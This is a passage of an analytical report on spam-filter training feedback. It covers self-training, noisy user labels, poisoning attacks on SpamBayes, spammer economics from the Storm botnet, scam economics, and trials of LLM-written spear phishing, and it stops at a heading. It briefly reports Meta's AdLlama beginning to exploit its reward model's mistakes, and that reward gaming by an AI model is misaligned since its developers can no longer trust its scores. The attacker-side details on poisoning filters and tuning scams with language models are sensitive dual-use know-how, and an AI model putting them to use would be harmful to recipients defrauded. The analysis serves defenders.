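Naive Bayes missed far less spam than the plug-in whose verdicts it had learned from. The plug-in compared each message with spam that other users had already reported, so what it missed depended mainly on whether anyone had reported something similar. Such errors are effectively random for a classifier that counts words. If the plug-in misses 6.64 percent of the spam at random, the word in the earlier example gets about 934 spam labels and 166 legitimate ones. The ratio falls from 10 to 5.6, but the word still indicates spam, so the new filter can catch spam that the plug-in missed.

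Logistic regression did barely better than the plug-in because it learned to reproduce the plug-in's errors. It relies on whatever best separates the two piles of messages, which can include clues to the existing filter's mistakes. SpamAssassin was the hardest filter to improve on, as Cormack and Mojdeh had predicted, because many of its rules match patterns in the text, and a new filter can learn those patterns along with their faults. The new filter had still learned something useful, since adding SpamAssassin's score to the naive Bayes score reduced the misses to 9.13 percent.

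The same reasoning applies to a language model that labels mail for a text classifier. Both judge the wording, so a fraudulent invoice that reads like a real one may mislead both. A classifier would probably learn more from labels based on evidence it doesn't have, such as the sender's history or where a link leads.

People's labels worked much better in every test, and few were needed. The filter in the last column requested 1,000 labels for the contest mail, or 0.8 percent of the messages. The person whose mail made up the other collection had to judge 3,843 messages, or 1.4 percent. However, Cormack and Mojdeh chose the thresholds afterwards to match the false positive rates, which a provider can't do in advance.

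### Feedback that comes only from the inbox

Reports from users can correct the labels in the worked example, but the word counts as a sign of spam only if people report more than half of the 900 delivered spam messages. If they report exactly half, the labels become 550 spam and 550 legitimate, and the word is no use as a clue.

The opposite mistake, blocking legitimate mail, is harder to correct. Suppose a word occurs in 100 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the filter blocks all of the spam and 900 of the legitimate messages. It has then labeled 1,000 messages as spam and 100 as legitimate, again the reverse of the truth. Users have no spam to report in their inboxes, because everything the filter delivered was legitimate. The 900 errors are in the spam folder, and each one stays in the training data as spam unless its recipient finds it there.

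Survey answers about how often people check their spam folders depend on who is asked. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer security trade magazine's website, in which 52 percent said they regularly checked for lost messages and 12 percent said they never did. Taylor and Fingal's *The War Against Spam* (2007) reports that Gmail's users rarely looked, but they probably cared less about filtering than the magazine's visitors did. Even someone who checks regularly may only skim a long list of subject lines.

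Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied one-sided feedback in general. In their model, a learner is shown one apple after another and decides whether to taste each one. Tasting a bad apple is a mistake, and so is rejecting a good one, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. For a spam filter, delivering a message corresponds to tasting it. The three researchers adapted ordinary learning methods by having them randomly accept some items they would otherwise reject, and proved limits on the total number of mistakes. The probability of these extra tastings falls over time, which makes sense if good apples always look the same. Because spam and legitimate mail keep changing, a mail provider would have to deliver some suspicious messages indefinitely.

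Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, found that this kind of feedback can severely impair the Perceptron, an early learning method that changes its weights only after a mistake. A Perceptron filter can learn of a mistake only when spam reaches the inbox. Each correction makes the filter stricter towards the words in that message, and none makes it more lenient, so it can end up blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

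Random tasting fixes this, but it used more labels than necessary in Sculley's experiments. Two other approaches could do significantly better. One requests labels selectively. The other is a margin-based learner, which adjusts its weights after narrowly correct decisions as well as after mistakes. It can learn from legitimate messages that it only just delivered, and these adjustments make the filter more lenient again. But a legitimate message that scores far above the threshold still never reaches the inbox, so the learner gets no correction for its most confident false positives.

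### When people's reports are wrong

Users also mislabel mail, and different users tend to make the same mistakes. A website called SpamOrHam showed visitors random messages from a public collection and asked whether each was spam (Virus Bulletin, 2006). In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) compared the visitors' answers with labels that TREC's organisers had made more carefully. They used 80,476 messages with at least two answers each and picked two answers per message at random.

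The first answer disagreed with the organisers on 6.9 percent of the messages. Volunteers marked 10.5 percent of the legitimate mail as spam and 4.2 percent of the spam as legitimate. Of the 5,535 cases where the first answer was wrong by the organisers' standard, the second was also wrong in 1,467, or 27 percent. That is about four times the overall error rate, so some messages must be much easier to misjudge than others. The volunteers were reading strangers' mail and couldn't know who had subscribed to what, but Cormack and Kołcz cite similar error rates of 3 to 7 percent for people classifying messages in general.

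Shared labeling mistakes do more harm than random ones. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. If people mislabel 7 percent of all messages at random, the messages with that word get 937 spam labels and 163 legitimate ones, which is accurate enough for the filter to still treat the word as a sign of spam. If the same number of errors all fall on airline newsletters, the filter learns to block airline newsletters.

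Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that inaccurate labels could harm or even break leading filters. According to Cormack and Kołcz's summary, volunteers' errors did more damage than randomly generated ones. One filter that Sculley and Cormack had adjusted to tolerate errors did well with random errors but was mediocre with human ones. Several remedies helped, but none came close to the results with accurate labels. However, Cormack and Mojdeh report that 5 percent of wrong labels hardly affects naive Bayes, and that a suitable filter can have an error rate many times lower than that of its training labels.

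Some disagreements about spam have no right answer, because some people want shopping news that others consider spam. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, found that the most reliable way to learn to recognise such mail was to look for campaigns in which users had labelled near-identical messages differently. Treating this mail separately improved an ordinary spam filter even when detection was imperfect. Malicious reports need another remedy, since a spammer with many accounts can mark spam as legitimate. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes giving more weight to users whose earlier reports proved reliable.

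### SpamAssassin's automatic learning

SpamAssassin can learn without people. It adds up points from many rules, which check the text, the sender, or block lists (published lists of known spam sources). A Bayesian classifier that counts words also contributes points. By default, SpamAssassin trains this classifier automatically, treating messages that score above 12 points as spam and those that score below 0.1 as legitimate. It doesn't train on messages in between.

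According to SpamAssassin's documentation, the classifier's own points, which come from the Bayesian rules, don't count towards these limits. A message also needs at least 3 points from its headers and 3 from its body before the classifier can learn it as spam. The classifier therefore learns mostly from the other rules rather than from itself.

The manual page for SpamAssassin's *sa-learn* explains why SpamAssassin doesn't train its classifier on the classifier's own results. Doing so would reinforce the classifier's decisions, which is safe only if someone corrects the errors afterwards. Experiments strongly suggested that the method doesn't work well. Users also see only the total score, so if other rules override a mistake by the classifier, the user has no reason to correct it.

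However, the classifier can prevent a message from being learned. Cole (2014), in *learner indicated ham*, describes a message that scored 17.6 points on a system that required only 7 for automatic learning. SpamAssassin skipped it because the classifier strongly contradicted the score and classified the message as legitimate. Cole thought it was probably spam. This safeguard protects a good classifier from bad rules, but when the rules are right, it also prevents them from correcting the classifier's mistakes. An optional SpamAssassin setting does the reverse, training only when the classifier disagrees with the other rules. Cole points out that the better choice depends on whether the classifier or the rules are more accurate on a particular server's mail.

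Automatic learning has had mixed results. Cormack and Mojdeh report that it helped slightly in their earlier tests. They suspected that messages with very high or very low scores were the wrong ones to learn from, since a filter usually learns more from those in the middle. On the support forum of Proxmox, which makes a mail gateway based on SpamAssassin, a user posting as hellfire complained that spam consisting only of images was getting through. The rules added points to its spam score, but the automatically trained classifier subtracted enough to cancel them out. In 2023 Proxmox turned the classifier off by default in a change approved by Lamprecht (2023), explaining that it usually didn't help without manual training on many examples.

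### Poisoning the training data

Spammers can also mislead a filter with correctly labelled messages, because they choose what the messages contain. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. The attack messages contained a very large range of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labelled them as spam and trained the filter on them, so it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

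With 10,000 training messages, about 100 attack messages were enough to make the filter misjudge 36 percent of legitimate mail. The earlier three-word example shows why 1 percent can have such a large effect. That provider had 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, so 1 percent is about 20. If all 20 contain "tonight", its ratio rises modestly, from 0.2 to about 0.6. But a customer's name that had appeared in 5 legitimate messages and no spam was a sign of legitimate mail, and it is now about four times as common in spam. Most words are rare, so most can become signs of spam this easily.

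The attack was less subtle than the 1 percent figure suggests, because its messages were very long. When they made up 2 percent of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together, so a provider could probably notice them.

A narrower attack was designed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30 percent of the message's words, the filter stopped treating it as legitimate in 60 percent of cases. Nelson and colleagues tested this on only 20 target messages, with 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000.

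They also tested two defences. The first tests each new message before accepting it for training. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the errors on 50 other messages, and repeats this five times. Each message from the broad attack caused the filter to misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. The defence identified all of the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones. It failed against the narrow attack, because a message that affects only one future bid does not visibly increase errors on the 50 test messages.

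The second defence adjusts the thresholds after each training, on the theory that the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. With this defence the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1 percent of the training messages, the filter classified almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

In all these tests the attack messages were correctly labelled. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate might do more, including getting spam into the inbox. Self-training gives attackers this opportunity, because every spam message that gets through enters the training data as legitimate mail. Evading the filter therefore also poisons its training data. If a language model rewords the spam, each version that gets through will train the next filter to accept similar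 messages.

### Models trained on model output

Researchers have studied a similar loop in generative models, where each new model learns from text or images that the previous one produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that such models gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that keeping the original data and adding the generated data to it, instead of replacing it, can limit the damage.

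A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, from a batch of the same size each time, and the first estimate has a random error with variance *e*. If the second model sees only data generated by the first, it adds an independent error of its own. After *n* models the variance is

*n* × *e*

which grows without limit. If every batch is kept, the *n*th one makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its random error has only 1/*n* of the effect, and 1/*n*² of the effect on the variance. The total is then

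*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds about 1.64*e*, however many rounds of training follow.

A spam filter has an advantage over these models because it produces only the labels it learns from, not the mail, so rare kinds of message keep arriving. Its disadvantage is that its errors can be related, while the calculation assumes that each round's errors are random and independent. When a disguise works, the filter mislabels thousands of messages in the same direction, and it may do so again the next week.

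Keeping the original labels can slow this down. In the three-word example, people had labeled 210 messages containing "prize", 200 as spam and 10 as legitimate. Suppose spammers find a way to disguise their prize offers, and each week self-training adds 110 more messages containing the word, 10 labeled spam and 100 labeled legitimate.

| Data used for training | Spam labels | Legitimate labels | Ratio |
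|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Latest week only | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| People's labels plus 1 week | 210 | 110 | 1.9 |
| People's labels plus 3 weeks | 230 | 310 | 0.7 |

Throwing the old data away makes "prize" a sign of legitimate mail after one week. Keeping it delays this reversal only until the third week, unless the provider guarantees people's labels a share of the total weight. The original data also doesn't help against a trick that appeared after the data was collected. If the new word from the start of the section appeared in 20 messages that people labeled spam and 200 they labeled legitimate, adding the filter's own 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate labels would leave the ratio of spam to legitimate messages at exactly 0.1.

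### Labels that don't depend on the filter

To find false positives, a provider can deliver or check a random sample of the messages its filter would block. In the example where the filter wrongly blocked 900 legitimate messages along with 100 spam messages, a 2 percent sample would contain about 18 legitimate messages and 2 spam. Counting each one 50 times gives 900 legitimate messages and 100 spam. Adding the 100 legitimate messages in the inbox gives the true totals of 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam. *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent filing, describes a similar method in which users vote on selected messages, including some that the filter had marked as spam. Hotmail did something close to this with its volunteers. Some people will see spam that the filter would have blocked, so a provider has good reason to leave out anything that carries malware.

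A filter needs fewer labels if it requests them for messages it is uncertain about rather than for a random sample. *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering* (Sculley) studies filters that decide whether to request a label as each message arrives. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) reports results from the 2007 TREC evaluation that came close to those of full labelling, though only a small fraction of the messages were labelled. But a filter that requests labels only for uncertain messages will miss the errors it makes with confidence, so some of the messages to be labelled should still be chosen at random.

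Other labels come from events unrelated to the wording of a message. Stalwart's *Learning*, the documentation of an open-source mail server, lists several that the server uses for automatic training. Mail sent to a trap address counts as spam, as does mail from a sender on at least two block lists. When the filter marks a message as spam, Stalwart still learns it as legitimate if the sender is in the recipient's address book or the recipient has written in the same conversation. These last two rules correct false positives without anyone opening the spam folder.

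These labels have weaknesses too. A trap address accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker who finds one can use it for the kind of poisoning that Nelson and colleagues tested. If a criminal takes over a supplier's account and sends a fraudulent invoice, it comes from someone in the address book. Stalwart's rule would train the filter to accept the invoice, even if the filter had correctly marked it as spam.

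A fixed test set, which people label and the provider never uses for training, can show whether a new filter is worse than the old one, but only if the labels are very accurate. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6 percent of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5 percent will appear to have one between 5.5 and 6.5 percent. A filter with twice as many errors will appear to have between 5 and 7 percent, so the worse filter may look better. One way to get accurate labels with less labelling is to run several filters and have people judge only the messages on which they disagree, as TREC's organisers did for their 2005 collection. This doesn't reveal mistakes that all the filters make, which could become more common if they all learn from the same language model. A fixed set would show that a retrained filter had lost what it learned about the word "prize", but not that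 it was missing spam that used a new trick, so the provider also has to keep adding recent mail.

A filter that waits before training on a message can use better evidence. Cole describes how SpamAssassin may learn a message as legitimate at 12:00 because its sender and links are new, then give an identical message a high spam score at 12:05 because the block lists now include them. Some evidence takes longer to arrive, since victims of fraud may not notice it for weeks.

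The filters in the 2007 TREC evaluation got only slightly worse when labels stopped arriving. In a test on 75,419 messages that arrived over three months, they received correct labels for the first 10,000 and none after that. The best filter's ranking error rose from 0.0055 percent with immediate labels throughout to 0.0086 percent. A provider facing the spam of 2007 could therefore have waited for reliable labels instead of relying on the filter's own. Labels might go out of date faster when a language model rewrites spam every day, and waiting also gives spammers longer to profit from each disguise that gets past the filter.

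A provider can reduce that drawback by training on provisional labels and replacing them later. SpamAssassin records how it learned each message, so when a correction arrives, it can undo the message's effect on the word counts and relearn the message with the right label.

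## What spammers can learn from clicks and payments

Spammers may also have to wait for reliable feedback, because very few messages lead to a payment. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how few by intercepting part of a real spam operation.

### From sending to sale

The operation was Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Some of the infected computers relayed orders from a few master servers, and the rest, called workers, sent the spam. Each worker received a template, a list of addresses, and lists of words to fill in, so every message was slightly different. The workers then reported which addresses had accepted the mail, so the sender's feedback loop was already partly automatic in 2008, although it covered only delivery.

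The researchers infected eight machines of their own, and Storm began using them to relay instructions. They changed the links in those instructions so that anyone who clicked reached one of two harmless copies of Storm's websites. One was an online pharmacy that worked normally until the visitor pressed "Checkout" and got an error. The other offered software for viewing an electronic postcard. Storm's version of the software would have added the visitor's computer to the botnet, but the copy only sent a signal to the researchers' server.

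In March and April 2008 the altered orders covered about 470 million messages. The table combines two campaigns that used the postcard trick.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard software |
|---|---|---|
| Messages ordered | 348 million | 124 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 83 million | 31 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Visitors who tried to buy, or ran the software | 28 | 541 |
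| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 229,000 |

About three quarters of the messages never got past the receiving mail server, for reasons such as an invalid address or a block on the sending machine. Kanich and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the rest reached an inbox, but they had Storm send messages to their own test accounts. About 1 in 15,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail and 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, while Hotmail let none through. One in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something, while about 1 in 12 visitors to the postcard site ran the software.

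The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or a little over $100 a day. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 percent of Storm, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. That would be about $3.5 million a year if Storm kept sending at the higher rate, far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had claimed for Storm's spam. A spammer who paid the going rate of about $80 per million messages would have spent $28,000 to make these 28 sales. This was one reason the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves.

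The "sales" are purchase attempts, since the site never took any money and some cards might have failed. With only 28 of them, chance alone leaves a wide range for the true rate, from about one sale in 9 million messages to one in 19 million. Other products may sell much better. The best-known earlier figure, from a 2003 newspaper investigation, was 0.036 percent for a herbal stimulant, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to assume that their rate held for other campaigns.

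### How many sales it takes to compare two messages

Suppose a spammer sends two versions of a message to equal numbers of people to see which sells better. When sales are rare and independent, their number varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. If the weaker version averages *m* sales and the stronger one *r* times as many, the expected difference is (*r* − 1)*m*, with a standard deviation of √((1 + *r*)*m*).

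A common standard in research is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of seeing one that doesn't exist. This requires an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives

*m* = 2.8² × (1 + *r*) / (*r* − 1)²

If one version is twice as good, *m* is 23.5, so the weaker version has to make about 24 sales. At one sale in 12.5 million messages, that takes 300 million messages for each version.

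| Stronger version sells | Sales needed from the weaker version | Messages per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as well | 24 | 300 million |
| 1.5 times as well | 79 | 1 billion |
| 1.1 times as well | 1,647 | 21 billion |

A spammer who rents a botnet would pay $48,000 to run the first of these tests and make about $7,000 in sales from it. At its estimated full size, Storm sent about 900 million pharmacy messages a day, enough to test two versions in less than a day. Some results would arrive later, because a tenth of the visitors clicked between a week and a month after Storm sent the message. Someone who sends 10 million messages a week would need more than a year to run the same test, and the filter would have changed many times by then.

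Spammers can act on weaker evidence than a researcher would need. They could send 37.5 million copies of each version and choose whichever sold more. With expected sales of 3 and 6, the better version would sell more about 80 percent of the time and less 12 percent of the time, with ties making up the rest. A wrong choice does the spammer little harm, since they can always test again.

Even so, the shortage of sales limits what a spammer can gain from a language model. The model can write a thousand versions as easily as two, but the spammer needs sales from each version to judge how well it works. Storm would take about six weeks to send 37.5 million copies of each of the thousand versions. With so few sales per version, some would appear to sell best only by luck.

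The business that takes the payments can learn faster than any one spammer. By 2010, most people who advertised goods by spam worked on commission for "affiliate programs", which ran the online stores and processed the orders that many spammers brought in. Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, in *Show Me the Money*, estimated the number of orders by placing some themselves. The stores numbered orders consecutively, so the gap between two order numbers showed how many other orders had come in between them. Seven pharmacies together received more than 82,000 orders a month, including some that later failed and some from customers who hadn't come through email.

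That is an average of nearly 12,000 orders per pharmacy. Detecting a 10 percent difference between two messages takes about 3,500 orders in total, so a pharmacy could do it in nine days if all its orders came from those two messages. It would also need to know which message had brought in each customer. Storm's own links had no identifying code, so the *Spamalytics* researchers had to add one to every pharmacy link.

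### Clicks and delivery as substitutes

Clicks are far more common than sales. One pharmacy message in 33,000 led to a visit, so a spammer could collect 24 visits from about 800,000 messages, compared with 300 million messages for 24 sales. A spammer could detect even a 10 percent difference in clicks between versions after sending 54 million messages of each.

However, the message that gets the most clicks may not make the most sales. Suppose a message promising free pills gets twice as many clicks as one that states a price, but its visitors are a quarter as likely to buy. A spammer who goes by clicks will choose the free-pills message, even though it makes half as many sales.

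Many clicks come from crawlers, programs that security companies use to automatically visit links in suspected spam. Crawlers made 87 percent of the page requests to the copied pharmacy, and nearly 30 percent of their visits came within 20 seconds of Storm receiving the order to send. Kanich and colleagues used several rules to exclude them. A spammer who doesn't exclude them may learn which messages interest security companies rather than customers. The defenders would then be contaminating the spammer's training data, much as spammers can poison a filter's. No crawler tried to buy anything, so crawlers didn't distort the sales figures.

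Delivery reports are the most plentiful feedback and can be the most misleading. Storm's workers counted a message as delivered once a mail server accepted it. Gmail accepted a significant share of Storm's messages but then put nearly all of them in the spam folder, so the reports would have made Gmail look like a much easier target than it was. Acceptance also depended heavily on which machine sent the message. Of the workers that sent reports, 81 percent appeared on one widely used block list, and rewording their messages would not have helped.

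A spammer can use a test account to see whether a message reached the inbox. But at Gmail's rate of 1 in 15,000, the spammer would have to send about 350,000 test messages to get 24 into the inbox. Against a good filter, delivery can be too rare to show small improvements. A handful of tests would still reveal a large improvement, such as a new version that reaches the inbox half the time.

Criminals who want to infect computers get better feedback than those who want to sell pills, because the postcard messages caused an infection about 54 times as often as the pharmacy messages made a sale. Criminals spreading infections could therefore tell which of two versions of a message works better after sending about 5.5 million copies of each.

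### Training a language model on clicks

Testing every version separately ignores what the versions have in common. If messages that open with a question tend to do well, a model can learn this from thousands of different messages, even if none got enough clicks to judge on its own. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta has done this lawfully with advertisements. Meta's model, AdLlama, rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways, and the advertiser chooses which versions to use.

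The training data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same ad and tested them on Facebook with the same picture and audience. The researchers took texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs, noting which text in each pair had the higher click rate. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score so that

probability that A gets the higher click rate = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

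Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of one point raises a text's chance to 73 percent. On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Chance probably explains part of the low accuracy. A text with 2,000 views and a 3 percent click rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so the worse of two similar texts often wins.

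The next step was to train the language model itself, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate good ads. It wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to increase

score − β × difference from the original model − α × length

The second term stops the language model from changing too much, and the third counters its tendency to write long texts. When training went on too long, the scores kept rising but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, probably because the language model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the language model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

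Meta then ran a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States, randomly giving each one either AdLlama or the model that only imitated good ads. The trial covered about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the increase of roughly 0.7 to 13 percent. Because the comparison was with another language model, the trial doesn't show how AdLlama compares with a human copywriter.

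Even Meta trained on clicks, because purchase data was too sparse and noisy. It also did only one round of training. The model learned from old ads that people had written, and Meta didn't use the results of the model's own ads to train it further. The trial shows that audience response can improve a model's writing, but not how much repeated rounds would improve it.

A spammer could copy the method, since 7 billion parameters is small for a language model, but would struggle to get comparable data. Facebook's click rate of about 3 percent is a thousand times that of Storm's pharmacy messages, so a spammer would have to send about 2 million messages to collect as many clicks as an ad gets from 2,000 views. Meta had about 5.5 million human-written texts to learn from. Sending 2 million messages for each of that many texts would take 11 trillion messages, or three months of all the world's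 spam at the 2008 estimate of 120 billion a day. A spammer could settle for much less data and a weaker model, or start with a language model that already writes persuasive advertisements.

Meta also knows how many people saw each text. A spammer who gets no click can't tell whether the recipient was uninterested or the filter blocked the message. A reward model trained on this data would learn partly what people respond to and partly what the current filter lets through. This would work for the spammer until the filter changed, when some of what the model had learned would become wrong. Meta willingly delivers its advertisers' texts, so its click data doesn't go out of date for this reason.

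### Targeted fraud and the cost of conversation

A fraud with a much higher success rate needs far fewer messages. If one recipient in 1,000 pays, it takes 24,000 messages per version to get the 24 payments needed to recognise a message that is twice as good. If one in 100 pays, it takes 2,400. A language model could write that many individual messages, so in principle such a fraudster could learn directly from payments.

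Fraudsters care about the size of payments as well as their number, and one company may lose a hundred times as much as another. If the standard deviation of the amounts is as large as their average, comparing total income takes twice as many payments as comparing the number of payments, or about 48 from the weaker version.

Many frauds also require a long exchange of messages before anyone pays. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used the effort this takes to explain why so many scam emails tell an absurd story. In one online collection of such emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries, although many people already associated Nigeria with scams.

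Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but a person then has to correspond with everyone who replies. Someone who replies and later backs out is a false positive for the scammer. Answering every reply is profitable only if

share of repliers who pay > cost of a failed conversation / (gain from a victim + cost of a failed conversation)

If pursuing each reply costs a spammer $20 and each victim brings a net gain of $2,000, about 1 percent of those who reply have to pay for the spammer to break even. The table compares two opening emails, using invented numbers of replies.

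| Opening email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per failed conversation | Profit at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 5 | −$9,900 | $9,900 |
| Far-fetched | 100 | 3 | $4,060 | $5,990 |

When people answer the replies by hand, the far-fetched email makes more money even though it finds fewer victims. It puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, so only the most gullible people reply. The pattern in the emails fits this explanation but is indirect evidence, because scammers may have copied one another and Herley had no data on how much the different emails earned.

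If a language model conducts the conversations, the far-fetched story loses its advantage. In this example, the believable email becomes more profitable once a failed conversation costs less than about $4.45. By Herley's argument, automation should therefore lead to more plausible scams, aimed at people who would once have taken too much of the scammer's time.

Cheap conversations would also make it easier to learn who is likely to pay. Herley described a Catch-22 for scams with few potential victims. The scammer has to predict accurately who will pay to make a profit, but learning to do so might take hundreds of examples of victims. Finding those victims means paying for many failed conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37 percent chance that the first 1,000 all fail. Those 1,000 conversations would cost a beginner $20,000 at $20 each, but only $100 at 10 cents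 each. The scammer also gets feedback long before anyone pays, such as where in the conversation people stop replying.

Automation would also weaken a defence Herley suggested, which is to send scammers plausible replies from people who will never pay. Volunteers known as scambaiters already do this by hand. It works by wasting the scammer's time, but a program could handle the replies with little human effort. The false replies would still make it harder to tell from replies alone which emails work, though they wouldn't affect the record of payments.

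Spammers would still have some costs, such as recruiting people to move the money. A believable email also draws in more people who get suspicious halfway through, and some of them will report the sender to their bank or email provider.

### Payment as a weak point

Spammers who sell goods need a bank that will accept card payments for them. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed links from nearly a billion spam-advertised addresses over three months in 2010 and bought goods from the stores behind them. They obtained bank records for 76 of the purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and software that the spam advertised.

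Banks were much harder to replace than other parts of the business. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and spammers could rent new servers cheaply. But opening a merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks were willing to take on such risky customers. The researchers kept buying from the stores over the next four months. Many stores changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers' list.

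Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on such a list. With a modest number of test purchases, investigators could update the list faster than the stores could open new accounts. But the researchers expected political difficulties and noted that the sales might be legal in the countries where the stores had their accounts.

Visa and the owners of counterfeited brands soon tried something similar. Brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which identified the bank behind each sale and could fine it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that a concentrated campaign of this kind devastated card sales of counterfeit software. A less careful campaign against pharmacies did less damage, but some affiliate programs still closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer orders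 went through.

When its account was closed, a store lost future sales and could also lose money it had already earned. Banks often held back about 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's income for three to six months, and the store could lose all of the withheld money. It also lost its best feedback, because it could no longer tell which visitors' payments would have gone through, only how many visitors tried to order. Completed payments are still an imperfect signal, because customers can dispute a card charge months later and some buyers are investigators.

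These studies measured card sales of goods between 2010 and 2012. A fraudster who persuades a company to pay a false invoice by bank transfer doesn't need a merchant account, so closing merchant accounts does little to stop business email compromise. The bank that receives the transfer can still freeze the money if the victim reports the fraud in time.

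## Trials of machine-written messages on people and filters

Researchers can't measure how often a phishing message leads to a payment without taking people's money, so most trials send a harmless imitation and record who clicks the link. Filters are easier to test because anyone can run one on stored mail.

### Personalised phishing sent to volunteers and employees

Language models at first wrote less effective phishing emails than skilled people did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a trial with 112 participants, 19 to 28 percent clicked a link in a generic phishing email, 30 to 44 percent in one that GPT-4 wrote, and 69 to 79 percent in one that people composed with a psychological method.

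*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap. Spear phishing is phishing written for one person. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing emails. For two of the four groups, software built on a language model searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on it. Of the profiles, 88 percent were accurate and detailed, and 4 percent described the wrong person.

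| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from real spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people. Of the 24 who received the experts' email, 13 clicked, which is consistent with a true rate from 35 to 72 percent. The experts' and the software's emails both clearly beat the generic one, but a trial this small could miss a difference of 20 percentage points between them.

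The experts' result is also hard to interpret. The researchers themselves wrote one email for the whole group, about a research project broad enough to interest everyone in it. A formatting mistake affected 11 of the 24 copies, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38 percent). The difference may be due to chance, but the overall rate of 54 percent depends heavily on a few people.

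*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers started with only email addresses. Software searched for each address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, language models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised the information and wrote a personal email. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

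Of the people who were sent personalised machine-written emails, 10.0 percent clicked. The rate was 3.7 percent for generic emails written by GPT-4o and 4.1 percent for generic human-written ones, so personalisation almost tripled the rate for machine-written emails. The researcher's individual emails had the highest rate, 24.2 percent.

However, most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ in how they use email. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles, and between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked, depending on the email and the length of the profile. The average was roughly 6 percent, so personalisation seems to have not quite doubled the click rate among comparable people.

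More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Among people with the longest profiles, 6.3 percent clicked, compared with more than 12 percent of the others. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model strayed further from the facts when it was given a longer profile. But the typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a shorter one, a difference too small to explain why their click rate was about half that of the others. People with long public profiles may instead be more wary or receive more unsolicited invitations.

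### Why the click rates differ

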